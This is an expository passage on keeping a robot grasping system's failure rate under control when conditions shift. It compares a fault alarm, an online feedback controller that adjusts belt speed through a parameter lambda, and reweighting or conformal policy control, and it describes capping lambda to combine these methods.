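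When a factory fault is sudden, the alarm can be faster than the controller. Suppose a belt runs at quarter speed with five grasps a minute, and a torn suction cup raises the failure rate from 5% to 20%. If the monitor raises the alarm after 16 grasps, that takes about three minutes. In that time, a controller with a step size of 0.1 lowers the belt only from 0.25 to about 0.21 of full speed. But the alarm doesn't identify the cause, and someone still has to respond to it.

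Only reweighting and conformal policy control can act before the first loss, and only if someone can describe the change in advance. If half of next month's items will be bags, an engineer who knows this can choose a suitable setting today, while the feedback rule adjusts only after the robot has dropped some bags. But if the suction cup tears without warning, her weights are wrong, while the feedback rule still works if it has a safe fallback and receives loss reports promptly.

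An engineer can also combine these methods by capping λ. She can change the cap while the controller is running without losing the long-run guarantee, as long as the cap never goes below the safe setting. She could choose the cap by reweighting before the bags arrive, lower it when an alarm goes off and raise it again after replacing the suction cup. If she misjudges the new mix and sets the cap too high, the controller still lowers λ once the losses exceed the target.
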